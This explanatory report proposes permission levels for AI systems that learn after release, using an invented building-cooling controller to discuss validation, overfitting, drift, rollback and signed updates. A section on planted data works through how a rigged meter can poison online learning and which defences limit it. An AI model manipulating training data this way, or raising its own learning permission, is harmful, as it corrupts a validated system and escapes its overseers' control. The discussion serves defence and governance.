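# Permission levels for AI systems that keep learning after release, and the risk of overfitting to operational data

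## What a validated system is and how later data can change it

Some AI systems keep learning after release. A program that reads medical scans, runs part of a factory or answers customers' questions starts with a set of parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. If it then learns from operational data (the data recorded while it is in use, including the results of its own actions), those numbers change. This can be useful because sites differ and conditions change over the years, so a system that adapts may do better than one that cannot. But the tests done before release measured the system with its original parameters. Each later change makes those results a poorer guide to the system in use, and some changes make the system itself worse. One cause is overfitting, in which the model fits the data it learns from so closely that it does worse on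 other data.

One response is to give each released system a permission level from 0 to 5 that sets how much it may learn. Whether a level is sensible depends on what the tests proved before release, which is often narrower than the word "validated" suggests.

### What validation establishes

Validation is usually defined in relation to a purpose. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), published by NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition from ISO 9000, an international quality standard. Under that definition, validation is confirmation, by objective evidence, that something meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* also says that every accuracy figure should come with a realistic test set that represents the conditions of expected use. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, looks for evidence that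 a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that aviation authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

A validation result means that a specific version of a system, tested on specific data, stayed within a specific error limit under specific conditions. The validated version is the exact version whose tests supported the release, and the operating range is the set of conditions for which the provider validated the system. With conventional software, it is seldom hard to tell which version was validated, because the program does not rewrite itself between tests. A system that learns in use does something close to rewriting itself. EASA observes that the behaviour of a machine-learning model cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it, so new learning data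 strictly means a new model to test.

Someone also has to write down the operating range, which is harder than it sounds. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper with authors at the German Aerospace Center, points out that EASA's scheme depends on such definitions but gives developers no further guidance on making them. The paper offers a tabular language for writing them.

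The word "validation" can cause confusion because machine-learning engineers often use "validation data" to mean the data with which they choose among candidate models. The FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, calls these "tuning data" in its glossary because "validation" has a specific meaning in its regulations. The evidence for a release comes from a separate held-out test set, which the algorithm never receives during training.

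### An invented cooling plant

The example here is a large office building with a central cooling plant, and all its details and numbers are invented. Every five minutes, a learned controller reads the outdoor, room and chilled-water temperatures, then sets the valves that send chilled water round the building. It relies on a control model, which is the learned model a system uses to predict or choose its control actions. This one predicts room temperatures and electricity use for each possible valve setting, and the controller picks the setting that uses the least electricity while keeping the rooms comfortable.

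The provider, the company that builds and sells the controller, trained the control model on two years of records and held back a complete third year for testing. It compared the model's predictions with the third year's records, then replayed that year's weather in a simulation of the plant and let the controller set the valves. The controller passed for outdoor temperatures from −5 to 36 °C. In October the operator, the organisation that runs the building, put it into service and let it learn from its own log.

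A full year of testing is good evidence, but it covers some conditions much less than others. If only 60 of the year's 8,760 hours were hotter than 32 °C, those hours make up 0.7% of the test. Suppose the predictions of room temperature are off by 0.3 °C on average. If the error in the hot hours were 3 °C, the average over the whole year would rise only to 0.32 °C, and the system would still pass a test with a 0.5 °C limit. NIST mentions breaking accuracy results down by segments of the data, which is close to essential for this plant. Otherwise the documented operating range may well be wider than the evidence supports.

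### Training error, unseen data and overfitting

The provider kept a year of data out of training because a model's error on the data it learned from can differ greatly from its error on other data. For example, consider a much smaller model that predicts the cooling load, the heat the plant must remove, from the outdoor temperature alone. Suppose the true load is 100 kW at 20 °C and rises by 10 kW per degree, and sunshine, open doors and sensor noise push each reading 6 kW up or down.

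Two models are trained on four readings. One is a straight line fitted by least squares, and the other is a cubic curve, which is flexible enough to pass through all four points. Three more readings are not used for training.

| Outdoor temperature | Use | Reading (kW) | Line predicts | Curve predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | training | 106 | 103.6 | 106 |
| 22 °C | training | 114 | 121.2 | 114 |
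| 24 °C | training | 146 | 138.8 | 146 |
| 26 °C | training | 154 | 156.4 | 154 |
| 21 °C | held out | 116 | 112.4 | 104 |
| 25 °C | held out | 144 | 147.6 | 156 |
| 28 °C | held out | 186 | 174 | 90 |

Training error is the average gap between prediction and reading on the training data, which is 4.8 kW for the line and zero for the curve. Error on unseen data is the same average on the held-out readings, which is 6.4 kW for the line and 40 kW for the curve. The curve has overfitted, which in the terms of the FDA's glossary means it has captured the random fluctuations along with the underlying pattern.

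The curve's worst miss is at 28 °C, outside the temperatures in the training data, where it predicts that the load falls as the day gets hotter. A controller that relied on it would reduce cooling on the days that need it most. Any model may fail outside its training range, but the curve also does worse than the line inside that range, missing by 12 kW at both 21 and 25 °C, compared with 3.6 kW for the line. The curve still has the lower training error, so an engineer who looked only at that would have picked it.

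A model can also be too simple, which is called underfitting. A model that predicts 130 kW whatever the weather has an error of 20 kW in training and 28 kW on the unseen readings.

The comparison works only as long as the held-out readings are kept out of training. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, requires that test data not overlap with training data. So when a system learns from its own log, any part of the log used for learning can no longer serve as an independent test of the result.

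### Four things that people call learning

A supplier's claim that its product "learns from your data" may refer to any of four arrangements, only two of which change the tested parameters.

In the simplest case, a frozen model reads new inputs but its parameters do not change in use. The cooling controller sets its valves differently in July than in January because the temperatures differ, and it would return to the January settings if the January readings came back. The FDA calls such a model "locked", meaning that it gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use.

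A model with a stored memory is harder to classify. Suppose the controller keeps a file of notes, which it reads along with the sensors, and one note records that a certain valve sticks when nearly closed. The parameters are exactly the ones the provider tested, but the same sensor readings can now lead to a different valve setting, so the controller meets one half of the FDA's definition and not the other. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that language models work this way when they recall a user's name or read an uploaded file. An operator can delete a bad note or document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. Rollback, the return to an earlier approved version, works on parameters but discards the useful learning along with the bad. A memory still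 needs its own checks, because the original test covered the model only with what the memory held at the time.

In offline retraining, the provider trains a new version away from live use, tests it, and releases it as a separate step. The parameters change only between releases and stay fixed while a version is in use. FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, divides adaptation into two stages. The algorithm first "learns" how to change its behaviour, and the "update" occurs when the new version goes into use. Offline retraining leaves time to test the new version between these stages. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers of large language models update them this way.

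Online learning closes the gap. The parameters change while the model is in use, without a separate release. The straight line from the table is enough to show the mechanism. Its formula is 130 + w × (T − 23), where T is the outdoor temperature and w, the slope, is 8.8. A new reading of 144 kW comes in at 25 °C, where the line gives 147.6. A common learning rule moves w a small step in the direction that shrinks the miss:

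new w = old w + 0.01 × (reading − prediction) × (T − 23) = 8.8 + 0.01 × (−3.6) × 2 = 8.728

The prediction for 25 °C improves slightly, but the prediction for 28 °C also falls, from 174 to 173.6 kW, because both depend on the same w. The true load at 28 °C is 180 kW, so a reading from a mild day has made the model a little worse on hot ones. A single step hardly matters, and random noise in successive readings partly cancels out. But with a reading every five minutes, the controller takes 288 steps a day, and if the readings keep pushing w in the same direction for weeks, the steps add up. In a large neural network, different predictions also depend on the same parameters, though there are far more of them. In the extreme case, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses earlier skills when it is trained on new data.

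| Arrangement | Do the tested parameters change? | Can the same input give a different output? | What the original test still covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, new inputs | No | No, unless the design adds randomness | The system in use, within its operating range |
| Frozen model with a stored memory | No | Yes, when the memory changes | The model, with memory contents like those in the test |
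| Offline retraining | Yes, at each release | Yes, between versions | The old version only |
| Online learning | Yes, during use | Yes, at any time | The version at release, which no longer runs |

Official definitions do not always separate the last two rows. ISO/IEC define continuous learning as ongoing incremental training during operation, which is close to online learning. The FDA's glossary describes "continual machine learning" as change through a defined process, typically with validation of the changes, which is broad enough to include offline retraining. A buyer who reads "continuous learning" in a specification therefore still has to ask whether anyone tests the new parameters before they are used in operation.

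### Drift in the data and in the process

A frozen model's parameters stay fixed, but the setting where it is used changes. Drift is a change over time in the data or in the process the model represents, and these two kinds of drift call for different remedies.

If the next summers are hotter, the controller receives more readings near or beyond the top of its operating range. This is drift in the data, because the mix of inputs has changed while the relation between temperature and load has stayed the same. If a tenant installs a server room that gives off 20 kW day and night, the load rises by 20 kW at every temperature, and a model that was right last year is now wrong at all of them. This is drift in the process. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC,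 ONR and NRC), calls these "data drift" and "model drift". The second term can be misleading, since the model itself may not have changed. "Model change" is a clearer name for a change in the model.

The server room example is a reason to let the controller learn. Freezing the controller preserves the validated version but doesn't keep the operating conditions the same. A frozen controller's load estimate would stay wrong by 20 kW until somebody intervened. The nuclear regulators accept that models may need retraining to stay effective, but warn that retraining can cause overfitting or introduce new biases. They add that when a system adapts in service, earlier confirmation of its performance "can quickly become obsolete".

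*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a training chapter on AI systems that process personal data, lists two common strategies for dealing with drift found by monitoring, incremental updates with new data and full retraining. This choice is separate from the choice between offline and online learning. For example, a provider can make an incremental update offline, test it for a week and then release it.

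Drift and changes to the model can both raise the error in service. To tell them apart, an engineer can run the current version on the original held-out year. If it scores as it did at release but its error on this month's data has grown, the building has probably changed. A worse score on the old year suggests that changes to the model are responsible. With online learning both can happen at once, which is a good reason to keep an untouched copy of the validated version.

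### Who controls what

The provider chooses the model's design, training data and learning rule, decides whether the product includes online learning, and holds the test results. The operator has the plant, the sensors and the log, and usually controls whether learning is turned on. NIST notes that a developer and a deployer (its word for the operator) may see the same system differently, and learning on site increases that difference. Suppose the provider sells its controller to fifty buildings and each one enables online learning. A year later there are fifty different control models but only one set of test results. The provider has no record of what each model learned unless the operators send their logs, and the operators may not have the held-out year of data needed to check the models.

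A regulator decides what evidence a system needs before release and which later changes need fresh approval. Who must supply the evidence varies by sector. For a medical device, the manufacturer applies to the FDA, while the nuclear regulators expect the licensee, the organisation that runs the site, to demonstrate that it controls the risks. An office cooling plant may never come before any regulator, in which case the provider and operator settle these questions in their contract.

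The people whose data the system records have the least control. ISO/IEC list the "AI subject" as a stakeholder role, alongside providers, customers and authorities. In the cooling example, the AI subjects are the office workers, whose comings and goings show up in the room temperatures and perhaps in the door sensors. The controller learns partly from their habits, so someone who props a window open every afternoon slightly alters the control model, almost certainly without knowing it.

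## Six levels of permission to learn after release

In the cooling example, the operator let the controller learn from its own log as soon as it entered service. Nobody specified which readings it could use, which parameters could change or who had to approve the result. This put the controller at level 5 on the scale below, although the operator hadn't really decided on that level.

This report built the scale from distinctions that standards bodies and engineers already draw, but suppliers and regulators won't recognise the numbers. The scale covers permission to learn, which is separate from permission to act, so a learned controller can run a whole plant at level 0 and a program that only gives advice can be at level 5. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026), a preprint about software that revises itself, makes the same distinction between who executes a decision and who may change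 the rule behind it. Tan's example is a learned program that makes every decision about what to delete from a computer's fast memory but can't alter its own parameters.

### What each level permits

At level 0 the parameters stay as the provider tested them, and nobody keeps operational data for learning. The operator may still need logs for maintenance or accident investigations, but no training process can access them. At level 1 the parameters also stay frozen, but the operator keeps data that could later be used to train a model.

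Level 2 adds offline retraining. People select the data, and a named person or group approves each release. At level 3, updates go into service automatically if they stay within limits that people approved in advance. Level 4 allows online learning, but only for a few named parameters, each within a fixed range. Level 5 allows unrestricted online learning.

Retraining can start automatically without raising the level. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning*, an online textbook chapter, separates the trigger for an update from permission to train and release. A drift alarm can start a training run, but the system is still at level 2 if a person must approve the new version before release.

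A stored memory needs its own level. If the controller writes notes and reads them back without review, its memory is effectively at level 5 even if its parameters are at level 0.

### Published gradations

The engineer Chip Huyen lays out a four-stage plan for continual learning in *Continual Learning and Test in Production*, a chapter of her O'Reilly book *Designing Machine Learning Systems*. According to a reader's notes of the same title, the first stage is manual retraining from scratch, the second automates the retraining, the third continues from the existing parameters each time, and the fourth is continual learning itself.

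These stages mainly describe how much of the work a company has automated. The first corresponds to level 2. The second and third could be level 2 or level 3, depending on whether a person approves each release, and the fourth could be anything from level 3 to level 5. In Huyen's plan, the last stage is the goal, whereas a higher permission level isn't necessarily better.

The ISO/IEC terms don't form a scale, and the definition of continuous learning doesn't specify who approves the steps. Retraining has a separate clause in the same standard, which the Slovenian standards institute reissued in July 2026 (SIST, 2026). ISO/IEC also define "production data" as the data from which a deployed system calculates its outputs. "Operational data" is a wider term because it explicitly includes the results of the system's actions. A contract that restricts only "production data" may therefore leave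 it unclear whether the restriction covers those results.

Tan's own scale ranks how deep a change may go, from parameter settings to program code to the design of the whole system. Levels 3, 4 and 5 all fall under its lowest grade, "self-tuning". None of the six levels permits a controller to rewrite its own code, which would need a different kind of permission.

### One number and three choices

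Two systems at level 2 may have little in common. One provider might retrain a whole neural network every month on data from all its customers, with one engineer's approval. Another might refit a single coefficient with data from one building and require signatures from both the provider and the operator. Readers can't tell from the level number alone which data a system learns from, which parts of the model can change, or who approves the change.

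In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) describe a similar problem in research on modifying trained models. They argue that classifying techniques along one axis makes it unclear where some belong, so they describe 48 techniques by what changes, why, with what data, for how long, how much of the model is affected and what type of model it is. Their list doesn't include approval because they classify only techniques, so an operator has to add it.

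| Level | Which data | Which parts may change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None kept for learning | None | No change to approve |
| 1 | Recorded from listed sources | None | The operator approves what to keep |
| 2 | Records that people select | Any part named in the release | People, for every release |
| 3 | Records that pass preset filters | Any part, within preset limits on the result | People approve the limits, then automatic tests approve each update |
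| 4 | Live readings that pass automatic checks | A few named parameters within fixed ranges | People approve the names and ranges, but not each step |
| 5 | Anything the system records | All parameters | Nobody |

At higher levels, people see less before a change takes effect, but the risk isn't always greater. A level 3 update can replace every parameter overnight, while a level 4 controller might only be able to change one number by a few per cent.

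Restricting learning to a few parameters doesn't guarantee a small effect either. AI Engineer makes this point about low-rank adaptation, which freezes a large model and trains a small addition to it. The combined system's outputs can still change. Afdideh and colleagues point to editing techniques that substantially alter behaviour with very little computing. So at level 4 the permitted ranges matter as much as the list of parameters.

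One system can also use two levels. According to *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, many organisations retrain fully every month or year and make incremental updates in between when something is urgent. An operator could allow the incremental updates at level 3 and keep the full retraining at level 2. A useful permission record therefore gives the level and the three choices for each kind of update.

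### Restricting the data

Suppose the provider wants to retrain the cooling model on one month of the building's log. With a reading every five minutes, a 30-day log contains 8,640 records.

The first restriction is a list of permitted sources, with everything else excluded by default. For this plant, the list might include the outdoor, room and water temperature sensors, the heat meter and the electricity meter, but not the occupants' thermostat adjustments, which show what people asked for and not necessarily what the building needed. Afdideh and colleagues separate such traces of user behaviour from data that human annotators have labelled. In a hospital, the list might include only scans whose diagnosis a later test confirmed, because a model could otherwise learn from its own unconfirmed findings.

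A time window comes next. If the server room from the earlier example opened on 1 June, the building needed 20 kW less cooling in May, and a model trained on records from both months would be wrong for both. But a window that is too short may contain only one kind of weather, so someone who knows what changed in the building and when needs to choose it.

The operator then removes records from faults and maintenance periods. Suppose technicians shut down part of the plant for two days (576 records) and a room sensor was stuck at 21 °C for another three days (864 records). Removing both leaves 7,200 records. Each exclusion should continue until the building has returned to normal, which may take hours after a repair.

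This step can also remove useful data. If the chillers tend to trip on hot afternoons, excluding every fault removes much of the data on hot weather, which the original test already covered poorly. AI Engineer notes that sampling or weighting the remaining data differently can't recover examples that are absent. Counting the records in each temperature band before and after filtering helps reveal this loss. If only 3 of the month's 12 hours above 32 °C remain, the new version has learned very little about hot weather from this data.

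Records that pass these filters should still wait in quarantine before anyone trains on them, because people often discover faults late. If a technician checks the meters every two weeks, a two-week quarantine gives them a chance to find a bad meter before its readings reach the model. The wait also leaves time for outcomes to arrive, such as a test result that confirms a diagnosis. Level 4 can't use a quarantine, since the controller learns from a reading within minutes. Automatic checks have to catch the fault immediately, or the operator has to restore a copy of the parameters saved before the fault began.

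A provider with fifty buildings can also choose to label every record with its site and train each building's model only on that building's data. Pooling the data would expose every model to more varied weather, but it would also let a faulty meter in one building affect all fifty models. If a language model serves several companies, pooling may also reveal one customer's confidential text in answers to another. I would keep data separate by default and require specific approval to pool it.

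 Whichever the operator chooses, the site label has to stay with the record.

The label is part of a provenance record, which also lists each reading's sensor, the sensor's last calibration, the model version in control at the time and the filters the reading passed. Each training run needs a list of the records it used, so that if a meter turns out to have been faulty since April, the operator can find every version trained on its faulty readings. Deleting those readings keeps them out of future training but, as AI Engineer points out, doesn't establish that the existing parameters no longer reflect them. The usual remedy is to go back to a version from before the fault and retrain from there.

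### Planted data

Data poisoning means deliberately placing records in the training data to change what a model learns. A system that learns in use is more exposed to it, because an attacker needs only some influence over what the system records, not access to its parameters. Tan warns that a crafted workload could steer a system that revises itself, and the notes on Huyen's chapter list coordinated manipulation among the risks of frequent updates. Tan reports no measured attacks, but the mechanism is easy to work out for the cooling plant.

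Suppose the controller uses the straight-line model from the earlier example, with online learning of the slope, w. A filter discards any reading more than 15 kW from the current prediction. A tenant who pays for cooling by the kilowatt-hour rigs the heat meter so that, at 25 °C, it always reads 10 kW below whatever the model predicts. Every reading passes the filter, and each one changes the slope by the same amount:

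change in w = 0.01 × (−10) × (25 − 23) = −0.2

After 20 readings (100 minutes), the slope has fallen from 8.8 to 4.8 and the prediction for 28 °C from 174 to 154 kW. The true load is 180 kW. The filter didn't help because it compared each reading with a prediction that the earlier false readings had already lowered.

Comparing readings with the frozen, validated version works better. The same attack would then get only 13 readings through before the filter stopped it. But a tenant who knew the limit could stay just inside it, so the plant also needs evidence from a source the tenant doesn't control. The chillers' electricity use could serve, since it should fall if the cooling load has really fallen. Where many people supply data, as with a public chatbot, the operator can also cap each account's contribution, though this is weaker against someone with many accounts.

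An attacker may also plant data to target a rare condition, such as hours above 32 °C, where the yearly average would hardly show the damage. None of these defences is complete, which is a reason to limit both what the model can learn and the data it can learn from.

### Enforcing the permission

A written permission does little to restrict learning if the learning program can overwrite the model at any time, so the basic technical control is write access. At levels 0 to 3, the running controller can read its parameter file but can't change it. Training runs on another computer, under an account with no access to the live plant, and only a separate installation program can replace the file.

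The installation program accepts only signed updates. The approver's software calculates a hash of the parameter file, a short value that changes if any number in the file changes, and signs it with a secret key. The installation program recalculates the hash, checks the signature against it with the matching public key, and rejects the file if the check fails. At level 2, people hold the secret keys, and the program can require one signature from the provider and one from the operator.

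At level 3 the test program signs updates that pass. This makes the test program and its limits as sensitive as the model, because anyone who can edit them can approve any update. A signature proves who or what approved a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the update is good.

At Level 4, some parameters change every five minutes, so nobody can sign their values in advance. The provider can instead keep most parameters in a signed, read-only file and the adjustable ones in a small separate table. The learning program proposes new values, and an independent program checks each parameter's name and whether its new value is within the allowed range before writing it to the table.

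The version register records each version's hash, its parent version, the data behind it, the test results, the approver and the dates it was in service. If the hash of the running file isn't in the register, someone has changed the model outside the process. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* similarly argues for version control in automated retraining, where a team must be able to trace what changed and return to an earlier version. At level 4 the register also needs a log of individual changes. Tan proposes that evidence for a self-tuning system should show the change in its conditions, the settings before and after, and the outcome.

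Saving the parameters alone isn't enough. Many learning systems keep a store of past examples for further training, and AI Engineer notes that restoring old parameters doesn't roll back that store. If the bad readings are still in it, the restored model may learn from them again.

### The cooling plant at levels 1 to 4

The server room, again opening on 1 June, shows how the levels differ in practice.

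At level 1, the recorded readings show the 20 kW error, but only people can act on it. The operator could correct the estimate by hand, redesign the controls or ask for a higher permission level.

At level 2 the provider collects two weeks of readings, waits another two weeks for the quarantine and spends a week testing the new version. If both parties sign promptly, the update enters service on 6 July. By then the controller has been wrong for five weeks of summer, but people have had a chance to confirm that the server room, rather than a faulty meter, caused the change.

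At level 3, the provider's software retrains the model every month and installs the result if it passes the tests. One of the limits approved in advance is that no prediction may differ by more than 10 kW from that of the last version a person approved. The June update changes predictions by 20 kW, so the software holds it and the plant has to wait for people to review it. Level 3 therefore saves time on small, routine corrections but not on the sudden change, where speed would help most.

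The reference version in that limit matters because, if the software compared each update only with the previous one, four monthly changes of 6 kW could move the predictions by 24 kW without anyone reviewing the changes.

At level 4, the straight-line model, 130 + 8.8 × (T − 23), keeps its slope fixed. Only the offset, initially 130 kW, may change, and it must stay between 115 and 145 kW. After each reading, the controller moves the offset by 1% of the gap between the reading and the prediction. Ignoring noise and the small error in the slope, the gap starts at 20 kW, so the first step is 0.2 kW. The offset reaches its upper limit after 138 readings, or eleven and a half hours, with an error of 5 kW remaining.

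This is much faster than the five weeks at level 2, and the limit also protects against the rigged meter, which could now lower any prediction by at most 15 kW. But the controller would respond to a false rise in load just as quickly as to a real one. An offset also can't represent every change. If new windows altered how strongly the load depends on outdoor temperature, the slope would need correcting instead. Tan uses the term "saturation" for cases where no permitted setting fits the new conditions and the system can't detect this. An offset that stays at its limit is a useful warning, but saturation can also occur without the offset reaching its limit.

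### Raising and lowering the level

Raising a level should require agreement from both the provider and the operator. The provider has the test results and knows how the model learns, while the operator knows the plant and bears the consequences of a failure. In a regulated sector, the regulator may need to agree as well. The learning system should not be able to change its own level. If fewer reviews would save a team work, that team should not be the only one to approve the reduction.

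MLflow's *Continuous Training in ML*, a practical guide from a model-management project, recommends starting with scheduled retraining and manual review, and adding automation triggered by drift or poor performance only after the tests have worked consistently over several cycles. For the cooling plant, what the cycles covered matters more than how many there were. Six good updates between October and March provide almost no evidence about hot weather, so a request for level 3 should wait until after a summer.

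A long run of good updates can also weaken the review. Tan notes that drivers of partly automated cars pay less attention as the automation improves, and argues that human supervision of learned software has the same weakness. This is an analogy, not a measurement, but an approver who has signed thirty good updates may well read the next one less carefully. Moving to level 3 with strict limits could then be safer than staying at level 2 with only a nominal review.

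Lowering a level should be much easier. Either party should be able to do it alone, and some events should do it automatically:

- an update fails a test after it has entered service
- a permitted sensor fails or misses its calibration date
- the running parameters don't match the version register
- conditions leave the operating range
- a level 4 parameter stays at its limit
- the validated version predicts recent data better than the current one

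For most of these, the safest automatic response is to drop to level 1, which stops further learning but keeps the data for investigation. An update that fails its tests before release is less serious, and AI Engineer recommends pausing the affected learning or promotion while engineers trace the rejected version's data.

Stopping the learning doesn't restore the validated version, so the operator needs a separate rule for when to restore it. Returning to an older version makes sense if the current one has learned from a faulty meter, but it would bring back the 20 kW error if the current one has correctly learned about the server room. Tan notes that an attacker might deliberately trigger the mechanism that detects when a system needs revision. Similarly, someone could fake a sensor fault so that the permission level drops automatically and the controller stops adapting. The level should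 therefore drop at once but rise again only when people have found the cause and approved the return.

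## The trade-off between continual improvement and stable behaviour

A controller that has stopped learning will probably lose some accuracy as its building changes, but the size and timing of that loss vary widely among the systems researchers have tracked.

### Why frozen models age

Wear is one reason models used in industrial plants may need retraining. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a simulated defence for industrial control systems that relies on a digital twin, a software model that forecasts what the plant will do. Its developers imitated wear by changing the twin's actuator settings so that they no longer matched the simulated plant, and concluded that the twin needs retraining once the gap passes about 15%. Process plants also depend on soft sensors, models that estimate quantities such as concentration or yield between laboratory measurements. According to *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning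 for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026), these estimates can drift from the real process after maintenance or a change of feedstock, and collecting new samples and retraining may take hours or days.

A model that began with little local data can also gain from learning when nothing changes. *Adapting to Change* (2025) compares ways to update models of building temperatures. In buildings that stayed the same, models that started from scratch and received monthly updates had an average error of 0.58 in the first year, 0.15 in the second and 0.10 in the fifth. Most of the gain came early, which is a stronger argument for a period of learning after installation than for permanent learning.

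### How much they age

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of AI "aging", in which a model loses quality as time passes after its last training. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports that Vela, Sharp and colleagues found aging in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading this as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Studies of individual hospital systems have had more mixed results.

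Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a frozen model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict which patients will be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The model was trained on data from 2016. The researchers recalculated its scores for each year from 2016 to 2020, producing about 27.8 million scores. Among patients in the top tenth for risk, the share who had the predicted outcome fell from 18.3% at the start to 14.3% at the end. The researchers estimated that false alarms increased by 18,288. The scores did not change significantly from 2016 to 2018, and most of the later change coincided with the pandemic.

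Most of that fall happened because the outcome became rarer, not because the model got worse at ranking patients. The outcome dropped from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%, while the model still flagged a tenth of them. If the model had separated veterans who had the outcome from those who didn't as well as it did in 2016, the rarer outcome alone would have lowered the figure from 18.3% to about 14.8%. It would have affected a retrained model too.

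*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit of retraining more clearly. They trained a model on two years of emergency visits to an Australian hospital, then replayed the next six years. The frozen model's daily forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 beds, compared with 4.0 with half-yearly retraining and 4.5 with quarterly. (These figures come from the results table; the abstract swaps the last two.) A statistical comparison found no difference between the two retraining schedules. Even the retrained models' bed forecasts got worse over the six years.

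*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found much less ageing. The study tested six models, covering three conditions at two German hospitals, on data from later years, including the pandemic. The models' ability to rank patients by risk didn't change significantly. Their calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, shifted for sepsis and delirium, but their estimated benefit to clinical decisions didn't shift.

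In all three studies, ranking held up better than calibration. An operator who monitors only a ranking score could therefore miss important deterioration, such as a growing error in the predicted number of beds.

Retraining doesn't always restore a model's lost performance. In the fraud-detection test in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the frozen model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods. The best retrained model reached only 0.22 in the last period.

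### The argument for never stopping

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, not just regularly updated. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward signal how good its actions were. Their argument applies where the system still receives a reward after release but can't realistically find an optimal policy, meaning the best rule for turning what it observes into an action.

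They identify four sources of change, all of which could affect the cooling plant. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when cooler mornings change how tenants use the thermostats. The surroundings also change independently, through wear or the seasons. Goals can change, for instance if the operator switches to an electricity tariff that varies by the hour. Some situations, such as a record heatwave, never appeared in training.

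Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. With reinforcement learning from live use, it made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft let its system for matching drivers with riders learn from live results, and reported over $30 million in additional annual revenue.

Behdin and colleagues write that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative", because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. This objection is fair for a policy that is never replaced, but a level 2 system gets tested replacements. Behdin and colleagues also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule. They object that people decide when to retrain, which limits updates to what people know, but they give no evidence that human review causes more harm than it prevents.

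The paper's own experiment doesn't settle this either. A simulated motor has to raise a rod while friction builds up in the joint. One learner keeps updating for 250,000 steps, while copies saved every 30,000 steps run without updates. The copies fail as friction increases, but the learner copes. When no friction is added, the later copies do as well as the learner. The experiment doesn't test retraining the copies, which is the obvious alternative to continual learning.

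The commercial results measure acceptance and revenue, not safety. Cursor releases a new model every one and a half to two hours, which is closer to very fast offline retraining than to online learning as defined here. Lyft ran extensive experiments before its global rollout. Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly, which is hard to do without a version that people already trust.

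They also limit their claim to systems with a trustworthy reward signal. The tenant's rigged heat meter shows how easily a plant can fail to meet that condition. Their argument is a reason not to leave a model untouched for years, but it is only a weak objection to keeping each version fixed until a tested replacement is ready.

### What a frozen version preserves

A frozen version's test results remain valid as long as conditions stay within its operating range. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, calls for developers to repeat every pre-deployment test whenever they refine a model. If the cooling model's tests take a week, four updates a year require four weeks of testing, and daily updates can't all go through the same tests.

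Freezing a model also makes faults easier to trace. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms it developed. Two of them dropped to zero runs a week. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached the algorithm. In the other, changes to the technical architecture had cut the algorithm off. Retraining would have fixed neither problem, and nightly model updates would have given the team another possible cause to rule out. Behdin and colleagues advise treating saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", which would make it harder to connect a fault with a particular change.

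People who work with a stable system learn what it normally does. A technician who knows that the controller opens a valve to about 60% at 28 °C will notice if the controller opens it to only 30%. If the normal setting changes every week, the technician may not be able to tell a fault from an improvement.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that stored memory can make AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, less reliable over time even when the underlying model is frozen. Choosing a model because it declines slowly can also mean accepting weaker performance. In a comparison of methods for hospital models, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) found that the method with the smallest decline over eight years, 1.77%, also had the poorest worst-case performance.

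### The stability-plasticity dilemma

A learning system needs both plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep what it has already learned. More of one usually means less of the other, which researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. In a neural network, too much plasticity can lead to catastrophic forgetting, but the same trade-off arises even in a model with a single parameter.

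Suppose the cooling controller estimates the building's base load once a day:

new estimate = L × old estimate + (1 − L) × new reading

L is the share of the old estimate kept at each update. The level 4 controller described earlier used this rule with L = 0.99, although it updated every five minutes.

If the true load rises by d every day, the estimate trails behind it. Each day the gap grows by d, and the update leaves a share L of the total. The lag stops growing when lag = L × (lag + d), which gives:

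lag = dL/(1 − L)

Noise adds a separate error. If the readings have a noise variance of s², each update multiplies the variance already in the estimate by L² and adds (1 − L)²s². The variance settles at:

noise variance = s²(1 − L)/(1 + L)

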